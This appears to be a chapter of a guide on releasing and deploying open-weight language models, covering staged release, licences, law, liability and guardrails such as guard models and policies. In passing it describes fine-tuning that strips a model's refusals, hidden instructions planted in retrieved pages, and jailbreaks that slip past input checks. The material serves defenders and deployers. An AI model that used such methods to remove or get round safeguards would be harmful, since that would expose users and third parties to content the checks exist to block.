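A publisher that is unsure about a model can give a few people access first and postpone releasing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company said people could use the model for both good and harmful ends, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it under controlled conditions. It then widened access, including through its own servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

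If a publisher first runs a model only on its own servers, it keeps all the controls of a closed provider, including the option of withdrawing the model, until it releases the weights. During that time, partners may find problems that the publisher's staff missed, and people who defend computer systems get some time to prepare.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, don't report what the partners found during the staged release of GLM-5.3 or what finding would have stopped it, so it is hard to judge how much the stages achieved. Without a stopping condition, a staged release can end up only delaying the launch. Before the first stage, the publisher should write down which results would delay the next stage and who has the authority to stop it.

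The early stages can also miss the main danger, which is what someone could do by changing the weights. Traffic on Z.AI's servers reveals little about this because it comes from people using the model with its safeguards in place. To test for it, the vetted partners would need permission to fine-tune the model and remove its refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

In July 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling but held back those of the lighter Inkling-Small until it had tested them, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). From a safety standpoint, one might expect the smaller model to come first, because larger models usually have more dangerous knowledge that their refusals withhold. The order may simply reflect when each model was ready.

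### What to publish with the weights

The publisher also has to prepare what deployers will need once they have the model. Tse and colleagues cite as good practice a publisher that released a safety classifier (also called a guard model), a technical report and test data with its weights. A guard model gives the hotel chain a starting point. The publisher is well placed to test the guard model and the main model together and report how often the pair fails.

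The documentation should cover the measures the publisher took and how well they worked. For filtering, it should include the four details that leading developers have left out. For tampering, it should say what the publisher's own testers got the model to do, in broad terms, and how much effort it took. Tse and colleagues add that a publisher should disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

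Publishers can easily neglect documentation, even for a model as large as Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found its model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies, and found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on its training data. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open-weight models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. A deployer would want to know what behaviour Inkling might have picked up from those models.

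### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues combine these measures into a procedure for deciding on a release. The publisher assigns the model to one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the publisher does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Releases the weights with documentation and collects feedback on their effects |
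| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the publisher and the hosts take extra measures | Restricts or stages access, for example to vetted researchers or through its own servers |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release |

Four factors determine the zone: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. An acceptable model could therefore become unacceptable if laboratories stopped screening orders for dangerous DNA.

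The condition for green also covers versions of the model that no longer refuse harmful requests, so a publisher can't meet it just by showing that the model refuses them. The publisher has to test such versions, or have good evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous in any form. Based on Wallace and colleagues' results, gpt-oss would probably have qualified in August 2025.

The yellow category is harder to apply, because many of the controls that make a yellow model tolerable disappear when the weights become public. Staging the release only postpones the risk unless the model becomes green. The publisher should therefore show, before the last stage, that it has become green, either because the tests were reassuring or because society's defences have improved.

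Tse and colleagues say that if a model turns out to be red only after release, responsibility for reducing the harm shifts to the wider ecosystem. In practice, this includes hosts that can remove copies and defenders who can prepare for attacks.

The framework leaves a lot to judgement. Tse and colleagues chose not to set a separate test for each factor and recommend weighing the four together, so two careful evaluators could put the same model in different zones. They accept that people with different tolerance for risk will reach different conclusions. But a publisher normally judges its own model, and a company that wants to release a yellow model will be able to use the four factors to justify calling it green. Independent testers with full access to the weights would make that harder.

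*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines in July 2026, overlaps with much of this advice. It commits the company to thorough safety testing, staged releases and support for defenders. The company also wants to find out whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If they can, a publisher could leave them out of the release and lose little else. Tse and colleagues mention research that confines chosen capabilities to modules that a publisher can withhold, but so far this has worked only at small scale.

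As Casper and colleagues summarise it, the UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 advice covers training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of altered models, staged release and ways to trace models after release. It also covers guard models, documentation, identity checks and the withdrawal of models found to be hazardous. These sources agree, but they are not fully independent, because several of the institute's staff helped to write *Deep Ignorance* and Casper and colleagues' review, and Tse and colleagues cite all three.

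### The dispute over withholding weights

All of this assumes that a publisher might sometimes decide against release, which is controversial. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argue that publishers should release a model's weights only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be controlled. In their view, the lack of a widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly and nobody systematically tracks their misuse.

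Supporters of open release argue that withholding weights also harms people. Outside researchers can't examine a closed model's internal workings, hospitals with sensitive records may be unable to use it, and a few large companies gain control over who may use the models and for what. Supporters also argue that security defenders respond faster when they can adapt a model and run it on their own machines, without depending on a few closed providers. Tse and colleagues support this argument by citing NVIDIA's July 2026 announcement of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group.

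Releasing a model's weights can help both defenders and attackers, since they get the model on the same day. Which group benefits more depends on who can put it to use sooner. A software company can use a new model to find a flaw in its product, but its customers may take months to install the fix, and an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't installed it. The imbalance is probably worse for biological threats, because vaccines and screening systems take far longer to build than a model takes to download.

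A publisher can't undo the release of a dangerous model, but if it withholds a safe one, it can still release it next month and give researchers supervised access in the meantime. This favours waiting when the tests are inconclusive, especially if the model is clearly more capable than any other with public weights. The case for waiting is much weaker if the model closely resembles several already on Hugging Face, because a delay would inconvenience honest users and barely hinder attackers.

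## Who is responsible after release, under licences and law?

Once the weights are public, the publisher's main legal control over users is the licence, which sets out what they may do with the model and what they can claim from the publisher if it causes harm. Statutes add duties, mostly for publishers of very large models and companies that use AI for sensitive decisions. For an ordinary product like the hotel chain's assistant, the deployer bears most of the responsibility.

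### Permissive and restrictive licences

Many publishers use the MIT licence or Apache 2.0, both written for ordinary software. Both allow anyone to use, change, sell and redistribute the work, as long as they keep the required notices. Neither restricts what people use the work for. Apache also includes an express patent licence, which users lose if they sue someone for patent infringement over the work, as Chae and colleagues explain.

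Other publishers write their own terms. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (which cover Gemma models before Gemma 4) both include a list of prohibited uses in the contract. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, are reusable licences that also restrict how a model is used. They usually list about 13 restrictions in an annex, according to CEPA, a policy research institute.

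| Licence | Prohibited uses | Duties when passing on the model or a derivative | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the notices | No termination clause |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence, mark changed files, keep notices | Patent licence only, after a patent suit |
| Llama 4 | A use policy, part of the contract | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama", start a new model's name with "Llama" | After a breach, or if the user sues over intellectual property in Llama |
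| Gemma before version 4 | A use policy, part of the contract | Include the agreement, write the use restrictions into any further contract, mark changed files | After a breach |
| OpenRAIL-M | An annex | Pass on the use restrictions | The publisher may restrict use after a breach |

Under all five licences, the publisher supplies the model "as is", without warranty, and excludes most or all of its liability. The restrictive licences therefore impose more obligations on a deployer without giving it more protection.

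If the hotel chain builds its assistant on Llama 4, it has to display "Built with Llama" on its website or in its documentation. The rule that a model's name must start with "Llama" also covers models trained on Llama's output. If Llama 4 had generated the training conversations for Larch Concierge, the invented hotel model, the model's publisher would have had to call it something like "Llama Larch Concierge".

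Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based mainly in the European Union. This condition is easy to miss because it is in the use policy, not the licence. The Llama 4 models are multimodal, so a hotel chain with its headquarters in Madrid has no licence to run them. The chain may still use another company's product that contains a Llama 4 model.

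Google's terms count any model trained to imitate Gemma as a derivative, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights. If a company breaches the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the company must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". That right could matter for a model on Google's own servers, but Google has no connection to a copy on the hotel chain's machine.

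Restrictive licence terms spread for several years. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with use policies were replacing more open ones, measured by share of downloads. In 2026, two of the best-known publishers chose a more permissive licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced Apache 2.0 for the new models, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports the same licence for a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August. The old terms still govern the earlier models and their many derivatives. Amazon chose a restrictive licence for Ergo in December.

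### A use policy beside a permissive licence

Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and separately publishes a usage policy that restricts high-risk uses, among other things. Suppose the hotel chain uses Qwen in a way that the licence allows but the policy forbids. Chae and colleagues argue that Alibaba might be unable to enforce the policy.

Their argument starts from the open-source licence, which is a one-sided grant of permission under copyright and so takes effect without the user agreeing to anything. A separate policy that limits this permission needs a basis in contract, which normally means the user accepted it or at least had fair notice. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to such terms. Qwen's model cards and licences don't mention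 Alibaba's policy, which makes fair notice hard to show.

Even a company that had read the policy could argue that the licence allows uses the policy forbids. The Apache licence grants broad, irrevocable rights, and its conditions for redistribution include no limits on use. Chae and colleagues treat those conditions as a complete list that a separate policy can't add to. The Open Source Initiative's definition also rules out licences that discriminate against particular fields of use, so a publisher can't write a ban on military use, for example, into a licence and still call it open source.

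Chae and colleagues mistakenly cite section 9 of the Apache licence as showing that users don't need to accept the licence. That section is about people who offer their own warranty when they redistribute the work. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this citation.

Courts haven't settled whether a publisher can enforce its use policy against people who download the weights. The publisher would have a stronger case if it made them click to accept the policy before downloading. Copyright is also an uncertain basis for enforcement, because it protects human authorship, and Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than source code to qualify. If weights don't qualify, a publisher can't sue for infringement when someone ignores the licence, and would have to show that the person had agreed to a contract.

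The proposed remedy is a revised Apache licence with a use policy attached and a right to terminate after a serious breach. This would remove the contradiction, but the licence would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The draft also makes users cover the publisher's legal costs if they run the model in a country whose law restricts the model because of its training data. Deployers would take on more legal risk than under the original Apache licence.

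### Enforcing the terms

A binding restriction is of limited use if nobody can detect a breach. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Since a publisher can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar models on the publisher's own servers, public derivatives, and incidents that other companies report. A publisher can also embed a watermark or fingerprint in the model, but these marks are harder to preserve when anyone can change the weights.

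Chae and colleagues accept that use policies are hard to enforce, because laws differ between countries, the two sides of a dispute may have very unequal resources, and breaches are hard to find. But they argue that a policy can still set a shared standard of conduct, and that lawsuits are only one way to uphold it. They suggest making people acknowledge the safety information before downloading, letting users report misuse, giving well-documented models more visibility, and having hosts remove models with a record of abuse.

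These measures would work best on companies with a reputation to protect. The hotel chain would probably comply once it knew the rules. Requiring a click to accept them before download would inform the chain and create an agreement, which a policy alone does not do. The measures would not affect someone who already has the file and runs it privately.

### Restrictions that disappear from derivatives

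Publishers of restrictive licences expect the restrictions to apply to derivative models too. A fine-tuned or merged model inherits the original's abilities automatically, but the restrictions remain visible only if each person who modifies the model repeats them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often modifiers do so.

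Xu and colleagues collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced 1,033,781 links between models and their derivatives. They used a rule-based program to search the licence texts for restrictions on harmful uses. In a check against 200 licences classified by a person and a language model, 96% of the texts the program flagged contained such restrictions, and it found 91% of the texts that contained them. The researchers then followed 1,916 original models with these restrictions through 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away. A step could be fine-tuning, compression, merging or any other change that produced a new model.

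The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.3 steps. On the fitted curve, roughly a fifth still showed one after three steps. The decline was broadly similar for Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

A missing restriction doesn't always leave a deployer in doubt, since a model may have a clear permissive licence. Xu and colleagues also measured the share of descendants that had enough public evidence, on their own pages and those of their ancestors, to determine whether restrictions applied. This share was 38% after one step. It was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon", because from there on at least 80% of descendants lack the necessary evidence.

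The seven-step horizon depends on the threshold chosen. If the horizon were the point at which 60% of models lacked evidence, it would come after one step. Few deployers use models many steps removed from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that only 7% of downloads were of models with two or more rounds of changes. So for most companies, the information lost at the first step matters more than the horizon.

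Merging models adds another problem because the parent models can have conflicting licences. Publishers gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merged models that had both restricted and unrestricted parents, and to 4.5% of those that had only restricted parents. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues caution that the age of the models could explain part of it.

Ordinary software packages on PyPI, the main library of Python code, did better than models. Their licences became less restrictive over the first two steps and then levelled off. Each package lists, in a form computers can read, the other packages it depends on, so a company can follow the chain even if nobody repeats the licence terms. The two measures aren't identical, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that models and packages are legally alike.

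They also measured only what the public can see. A restriction may still legally bind a company after it has disappeared from the model's page, so deployers may have duties that they have no practical way of discovering.

Licence restrictions are even less visible in finished applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into 136,375 software projects. In 35.5% of links from a model to an application, a permissive licence had replaced restrictive terms. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project under the same type of licence.

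The 0.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks for the widespread non-compliance that Jewitt and colleagues describe. A developer can put an application's own code under the MIT licence and still respect the model's terms. As they note, AI licences commonly require the application to include the original terms, whatever licence its own code has. A breach therefore depends on whether the developer left those terms out, and a change in licence category alone doesn't show that. Jewitt and colleagues' software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it detected, so many developers could fix the problem by choosing a different licence.

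If the hotel chain finds a compressed copy of a Llama model that a stranger has labelled "MIT", it should trace the copy to the original model and read the original's licence. The stranger can't give away rights that only Meta holds. The code and the weights may also have different terms. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Kurdish speech models built on a system whose code has an MIT licence but whose pretrained weights may not be used commercially.

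That study also considers what counts as a derivative under Creative Commons licences, which were written for creative works. Some of these licences forbid sharing altered versions. It is unclear whether storing the same weights at lower precision counts as an alteration, and no court has ruled on the question.

### What hosts can remove or require

A host such as Hugging Face can act before a model is downloaded as well as after a complaint. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) notes that some publishers on Hugging Face use gated access, which requires people to apply before they can download a model. Hugging Face also includes a licence field in each model card's metadata. It could refuse to list models whose licence field is empty, and it can delist or delete a derivative that breaks its rules.

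Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a host could apply to models with no usable licence information. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest licence among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits a licence only if its ancestors' licences match, which gave almost the same results as the first. The third requires every model to have a declared licence status and treats a model as restricted if it has no licence to inherit. The table shows the average governance horizon, in steps, when the host applied a rule to different shares of these models.

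| Share of models covered | Inherit the strictest licence | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Licence inheritance helps little because many models have no ancestor with a clear licence, and one undocumented model also puts the licence of everything built from it in doubt. Mandatory declaration does better partly because of the simulation's assumptions. If a host labels an undocumented model "restricted", deployers get an answer, but it may be wrong. The simulation also leaves out uploaders who declare a false licence to get past the form. Xu and colleagues suggest going further, with a registry of derivatives or a licence record embedded in the weights, but such tools are at an early stage.

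Customers who rent a model from a host are still bound by its licence terms. Databricks, for example, lists the licences and use policies of the models it offers and makes customers responsible for complying with them.

### The EU's rules for publishers and modifiers

Under the EU's AI Act, the publisher of a general-purpose model is its "provider". Article 53 requires providers to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. Chae and colleagues explain that this duty generally doesn't apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if the publisher also makes public the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. A model card can often provide that information.

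Exempt publishers must still have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, according to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Publishers of those models must provide the documentation whatever the licence.

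The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or limit user numbers, so Llama 4's limit of 700 million monthly users would disqualify it. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions for safety, but a publisher could lose the exemption by attaching a broad use policy to its licence. It can keep the exemption by choosing Apache.

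Because of the exemption, a company that downloads a smaller model under Apache has no right under Article 53 to be told the model's limits, even though the publisher's documents may be its only source for how the model was trained. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models encourages publishers to document their models well and tell deployers about the risks, partly because monitoring after release is so difficult, as Özcan and colleagues note.

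A company that fine-tunes a model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, so for a model with 70 billion parameters:

> Original training on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
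>
> One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 operations
>
> Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

The fine-tuning in the example uses 1/5,000 of the compute needed to reach the threshold. To reach it, a modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens, which very few companies could afford. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 operations, about 80 times the compute used for the fine-tuning in the example. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes.

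This test is easy to apply, but it measures the size of a change, not its effect on safety. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo much of Llama-2's safety training. A company that published a model altered this way would not become a provider under this rule.

### Running a high-risk system

The AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI that it lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. If the hotel chain uses its model for this, it must, as a deployer, follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used.

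Those duties cover the case where another company supplied the recruitment system. If the chain builds the system from downloaded weights and runs it under its own name, it is also the system's provider. It has to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before using it. Neither the model's open-source licence nor staying below the one-third threshold exempts the chain from this. The threshold applies only to the duties for general-purpose models.

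The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month. The hotel chain's ordinary website assistant isn't a high-risk system, but guests must be told that they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious.

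### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Chae and colleagues, it applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the example took about a sixteenth of that many operations. Chae and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't cover most open-weight models.

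New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 report by the news site The Paypers. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028. A large enough open-weight publisher would have to comply with these laws, but none of the three makes the hotel chain responsible for testing its assistant.

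Federal review adds little. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models don't apply to open-weight ones. Tech Policy Press attributes this exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and says the exclusion seems to cover Chinese models that American companies use widely.

China puts more of the burden on deployers. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, and Özcan and colleagues describe them as concerned mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Under the measures, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China is responsible for the content as its producer. A hotel chain that ran a public assistant there would therefore be responsible for the assistant's output, even if another company had trained the model. The Chinese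 standards committee TC260 also publishes an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is guidance rather than law. Its first version, from 2024, warned that flaws in a foundation model can pass to models built from it.

### Who pays for a harmful answer?

A company can't easily blame its chatbot for a false promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and he relied on it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to a hotel's chatbot that invented a refund rule, regardless of who trained the model.

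The hotel chain would then want to recover the money from someone else. Providers of hosted AI services sometimes give their customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain legal claims. Cooley warns that companies running a downloaded model may have no such protection for answers that infringe copyright or are harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. Without an indemnity, and with an "as is" clause in the licence, the chain would have little prospect of recovering anything from the publisher.

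Llama 4's licence requires users to indemnify Meta against any third-party claim arising from their use or distribution of the model, whereas vendors usually indemnify their customers. If an injured guest sued Meta as well as the hotel chain, Meta could ask the chain to cover its costs. A company that rents an open-weight model may be able to negotiate better terms with the host, so Cooley recommends comparing the contractual protections before choosing between renting and self-hosting.

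A guest who never agreed to the model's licence may be able to sue the publisher directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of personal data, and they can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive doesn't cover a wrong refund, because the loss is purely financial.

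A more serious case would be an assistant that wrongly tells a guest with a nut allergy that a dish is safe. Even then, liability would be unsettled, because the directive covers software but doesn't treat information as a product. A court would have to decide whether the false answer was a defect in the software or bad information.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It is unclear whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away weights that help sell its other services, or whether weights without training code count as open-source software. A business that builds such software into its own product can be liable for that product even when the original developer is exempt. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes using the directive as a model for laws that would make commercial distributors of open-weight models share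 responsibility for foreseeable harm.

American courts have come close to ruling on a model supplier's liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed in May 2025, including one against Google as the alleged supplier of a component of the chatbot. The parties later settled, so the court never decided who was liable. The claim against Google also relied on allegations that it had helped build its technology into the chatbot, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model may not know that a product using the model exists.

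Liability is hardest to assign when a modifier comes between the publisher and the deployer. Suppose Larch Concierge tells a guest how to misuse a medicine, and the original Larch 8B would have refused. The modifier weakened the refusals but disclosed this on its safety card and advised deployers to add a filter. If the hotel chain ignored the advice, it would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. No court appears to have ruled on how to divide damages between the modifier and the hotel chain, or on whether the publisher of Larch 8B should pay a share for releasing a model whose refusals were so easy to weaken.

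## Which guardrails can a deployer put around the model?

The safety card for Larch Concierge, the invented hotel model, advises deployers to filter incoming messages. A filter is one of several controls that the hotel chain's software can use to check or limit a request. These controls work with different information, so each misses problems that another can catch.

### One request through a guarded assistant

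Suppose a guest called Maria asks the website assistant to cancel her Friday booking and refund her. The assistant can look up bookings and issue refunds.

The server first checks that Maria is logged in and hasn't exceeded the message limit. The rest of the system uses her login to identify her bookings. The rate limit slows down anyone who tries thousands of variations of an attack. Neither control checks the message's content, and both would admit someone who had stolen Maria's password.

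Next, an input check compares the message with a policy. It can block an openly harmful request before the main model runs, but it can't take the model's answer into account. It should also receive the recent conversation, because a check that gets only the latest message can miss a harmful request spread over several harmless-looking ones.

The server then adds the system message, which contains the hotel's rules for the assistant. These rules prevent many ordinary mistakes, but the model can still break them, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed.

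To answer Maria, the model needs the current refund rules and the details of her booking. Software searches the company's records and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, a step called retrieval. The search should run with Maria's permissions so that it returns no other customer's bookings. Retrieval doesn't check whether the refund page is up to date, and it can add a page with hidden instructions to the prompt.

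The model now writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. Its trained refusals apply here, though fine-tuning or compression may have weakened them. If the model requests a refund, the payment software can reject the call when the booking isn't Maria's or the money would go to a different card, no matter how persuasive anyone was in the conversation. But if Maria has two bookings for Friday and the model cancels the wrong one, the call goes through because it breaks no rule.

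An output check examines the answer before Maria receives it. It can catch harmful text whatever prompt produced it, including a jailbreak that the input check missed. It can catch an invented refund rule only if it also receives the real rules. It cannot undo a refund that has already gone through or take back words that the website has already displayed.

The server logs the messages, retrieved passages, tool calls and the result of each check. A log doesn't prevent mistakes, but without one the chain may never find out why the assistant cancelled the wrong booking. Some conversations should also go to an employee, such as those involving a large refund or a guest who mentions suicide. An employee can phone Maria and ask which booking she meant. But staff can't correct mistakes in conversations they don't see, and a confident wrong answer may never reach them.

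### Checking the question or the answer

A deployer can apply the same guard model to incoming messages, to answers or to both. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for its current guard model, an input filter catches unsafe content early, while an output filter gives the main model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe request and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

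Guard models and the datasets used to test them differ on what counts as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's guard models, found that datasets differ more on which prompts are unsafe than on which answers are. It suggests that some datasets allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will handle them well, while others are meant to keep risky prompts from reaching the model.

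For the hotel chain, a reasonable compromise is to block incoming messages only in a few serious categories and leave the rest to the output check. A parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix then gets a useful warning. This relies on the main model to answer borderline questions sensibly, so it is less suitable for a model that has lost many of its refusals.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

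Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to label text. Llama Guard 4 receives a conversation and a list of 14 hazards, such as hate, privacy and non-violent crimes. It writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazards it found.

A deployer can also get a score from such a model. Before a language model writes a word, it calculates how likely each possible word is. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes a guard model designed for use in this way. The model receives an image and a policy and has to say whether the image violates the policy, but the software reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of waiting for a written answer. If *a* and *b* are the model's raw scores for the two words, the probability of "Yes" compared with "No" is

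> score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With raw scores of 1.2 for "Yes" and 0.4 for "No", the result is about 0.69. A deployer would block this image with a threshold of 0.5 but allow it with a threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. A deployer can also set two thresholds, for example blocking automatically above 0.9 and sending anything between 0.6 and 0.9 to an employee.

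A score of 0.69 doesn't necessarily mean that 69% of similar images break the rules. To find the actual share, the company has to compare scores with its own judgements on a sample of real cases. It can then choose a threshold based on how many mistakes of each kind it will accept.

Qwen3Guard handles borderline cases with a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a strict and a lenient version of the classifier and gave this label to training texts on which the two disagreed. A deployer can treat controversial text as unsafe in a product for children and as safe in a tool for crime novelists, without retraining the classifier. Which of these two settings agreed better with the human labels varied across public test sets.

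Most guard models label a complete answer, but many chat products display each word as the model writes it. The deployer must either hold the answer back until the check finishes or accept that a user may read part of a harmful answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids this by labelling each token as it arrives, so the software can cut off an answer in the middle of a sentence. It attaches two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer.

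To train it, the Qwen team had to find where each unsafe answer became unsafe. They cut the answers off at successive tokens and had several models continue them. A cut-off point counted as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that point unsafe. The second condition was necessary because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

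### Writing a policy for a guard model

A guard model with fixed categories works well only if those categories fit the product. Llama Guard 4 has 14 hazard categories. One is specialised medical, financial or legal advice, which a clinic's assistant might give routinely, and none covers a hotel's refund rules.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that changing a traditional classifier's rules requires retraining. Such a classifier learns to imitate the labels people gave to thousands of examples, without receiving the policy itself. gpt-oss-safeguard, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, receives the deployer's written policy together with each text to be labelled. It reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict, so a company can change a rule by editing the written policy.

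OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online-safety group ROOST, recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. In early tests, policies of about 400 to 600 tokens worked best. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests stating the required output format near both the top and the bottom of the policy. A short policy for the hotel chain might read as follows.

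> Instructions: Decide whether the message breaks this policy. Return 0 (allowed), 1 (violation) or 2 (send to staff), followed by the rule that applies.
>
> Definitions: "Another guest" is anyone except the logged-in user. "Stay details" are whether a person is staying at the hotel, their dates and their room number.
>
> Violation: V1. The user asks for another guest's stay details, or asks the hotel to confirm them.
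>
> Allowed: A1. The user asks about their own booking. A2. The user asks to leave something at reception for another person.
>
> Send to staff: S1. The user reports an emergency involving another guest.
>
> Order: S1 overrides V1. V1 overrides A1 and A2.
>
> Examples: "Has Tom Reed checked in yet?" 1, V1. "Can I drop off a parcel for a friend?" 0, A2. "My father isn't answering his phone and he has a heart condition." 2, S1.
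>
> Return only the number and the rule.

Suppose a user writes that it's her sister's birthday, that her sister is staying at the hotel this weekend, and asks which room the florist should deliver to. The user is asking for a room number, which falls under V1. The message is also close to A2 because it's friendly and mainly about a delivery, but the policy gives V1 priority, so the correct result is 1, V1. The assistant can then decline to give the room number and offer to take the flowers at reception.

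Without the line on order, both rules would apply and the guard model would have to choose between them, so OpenAI recommends stating which rule takes precedence. The guard model also can't determine whether the user booked her sister's room herself and already has the number in her confirmation email, because only the booking system has that information.

A custom policy can also permit content that the default policy forbids. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for guidance on supplements to lower cholesterol. The guard model would label the question unsafe under its default policy but safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice. A clinic could write such a policy and still forbid questions about changing the dose of a prescribed drug.

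### Weak points of a policy-reading guard

Reasoning takes time and computing power, so OpenAI doesn't run its own policy-reading model on everything. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out relevant messages for the slower model to review. These classifiers have to flag messages even when the match is uncertain, because the slower model never receives the ones they miss. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company with that much data may do better to train one for its most serious risks.

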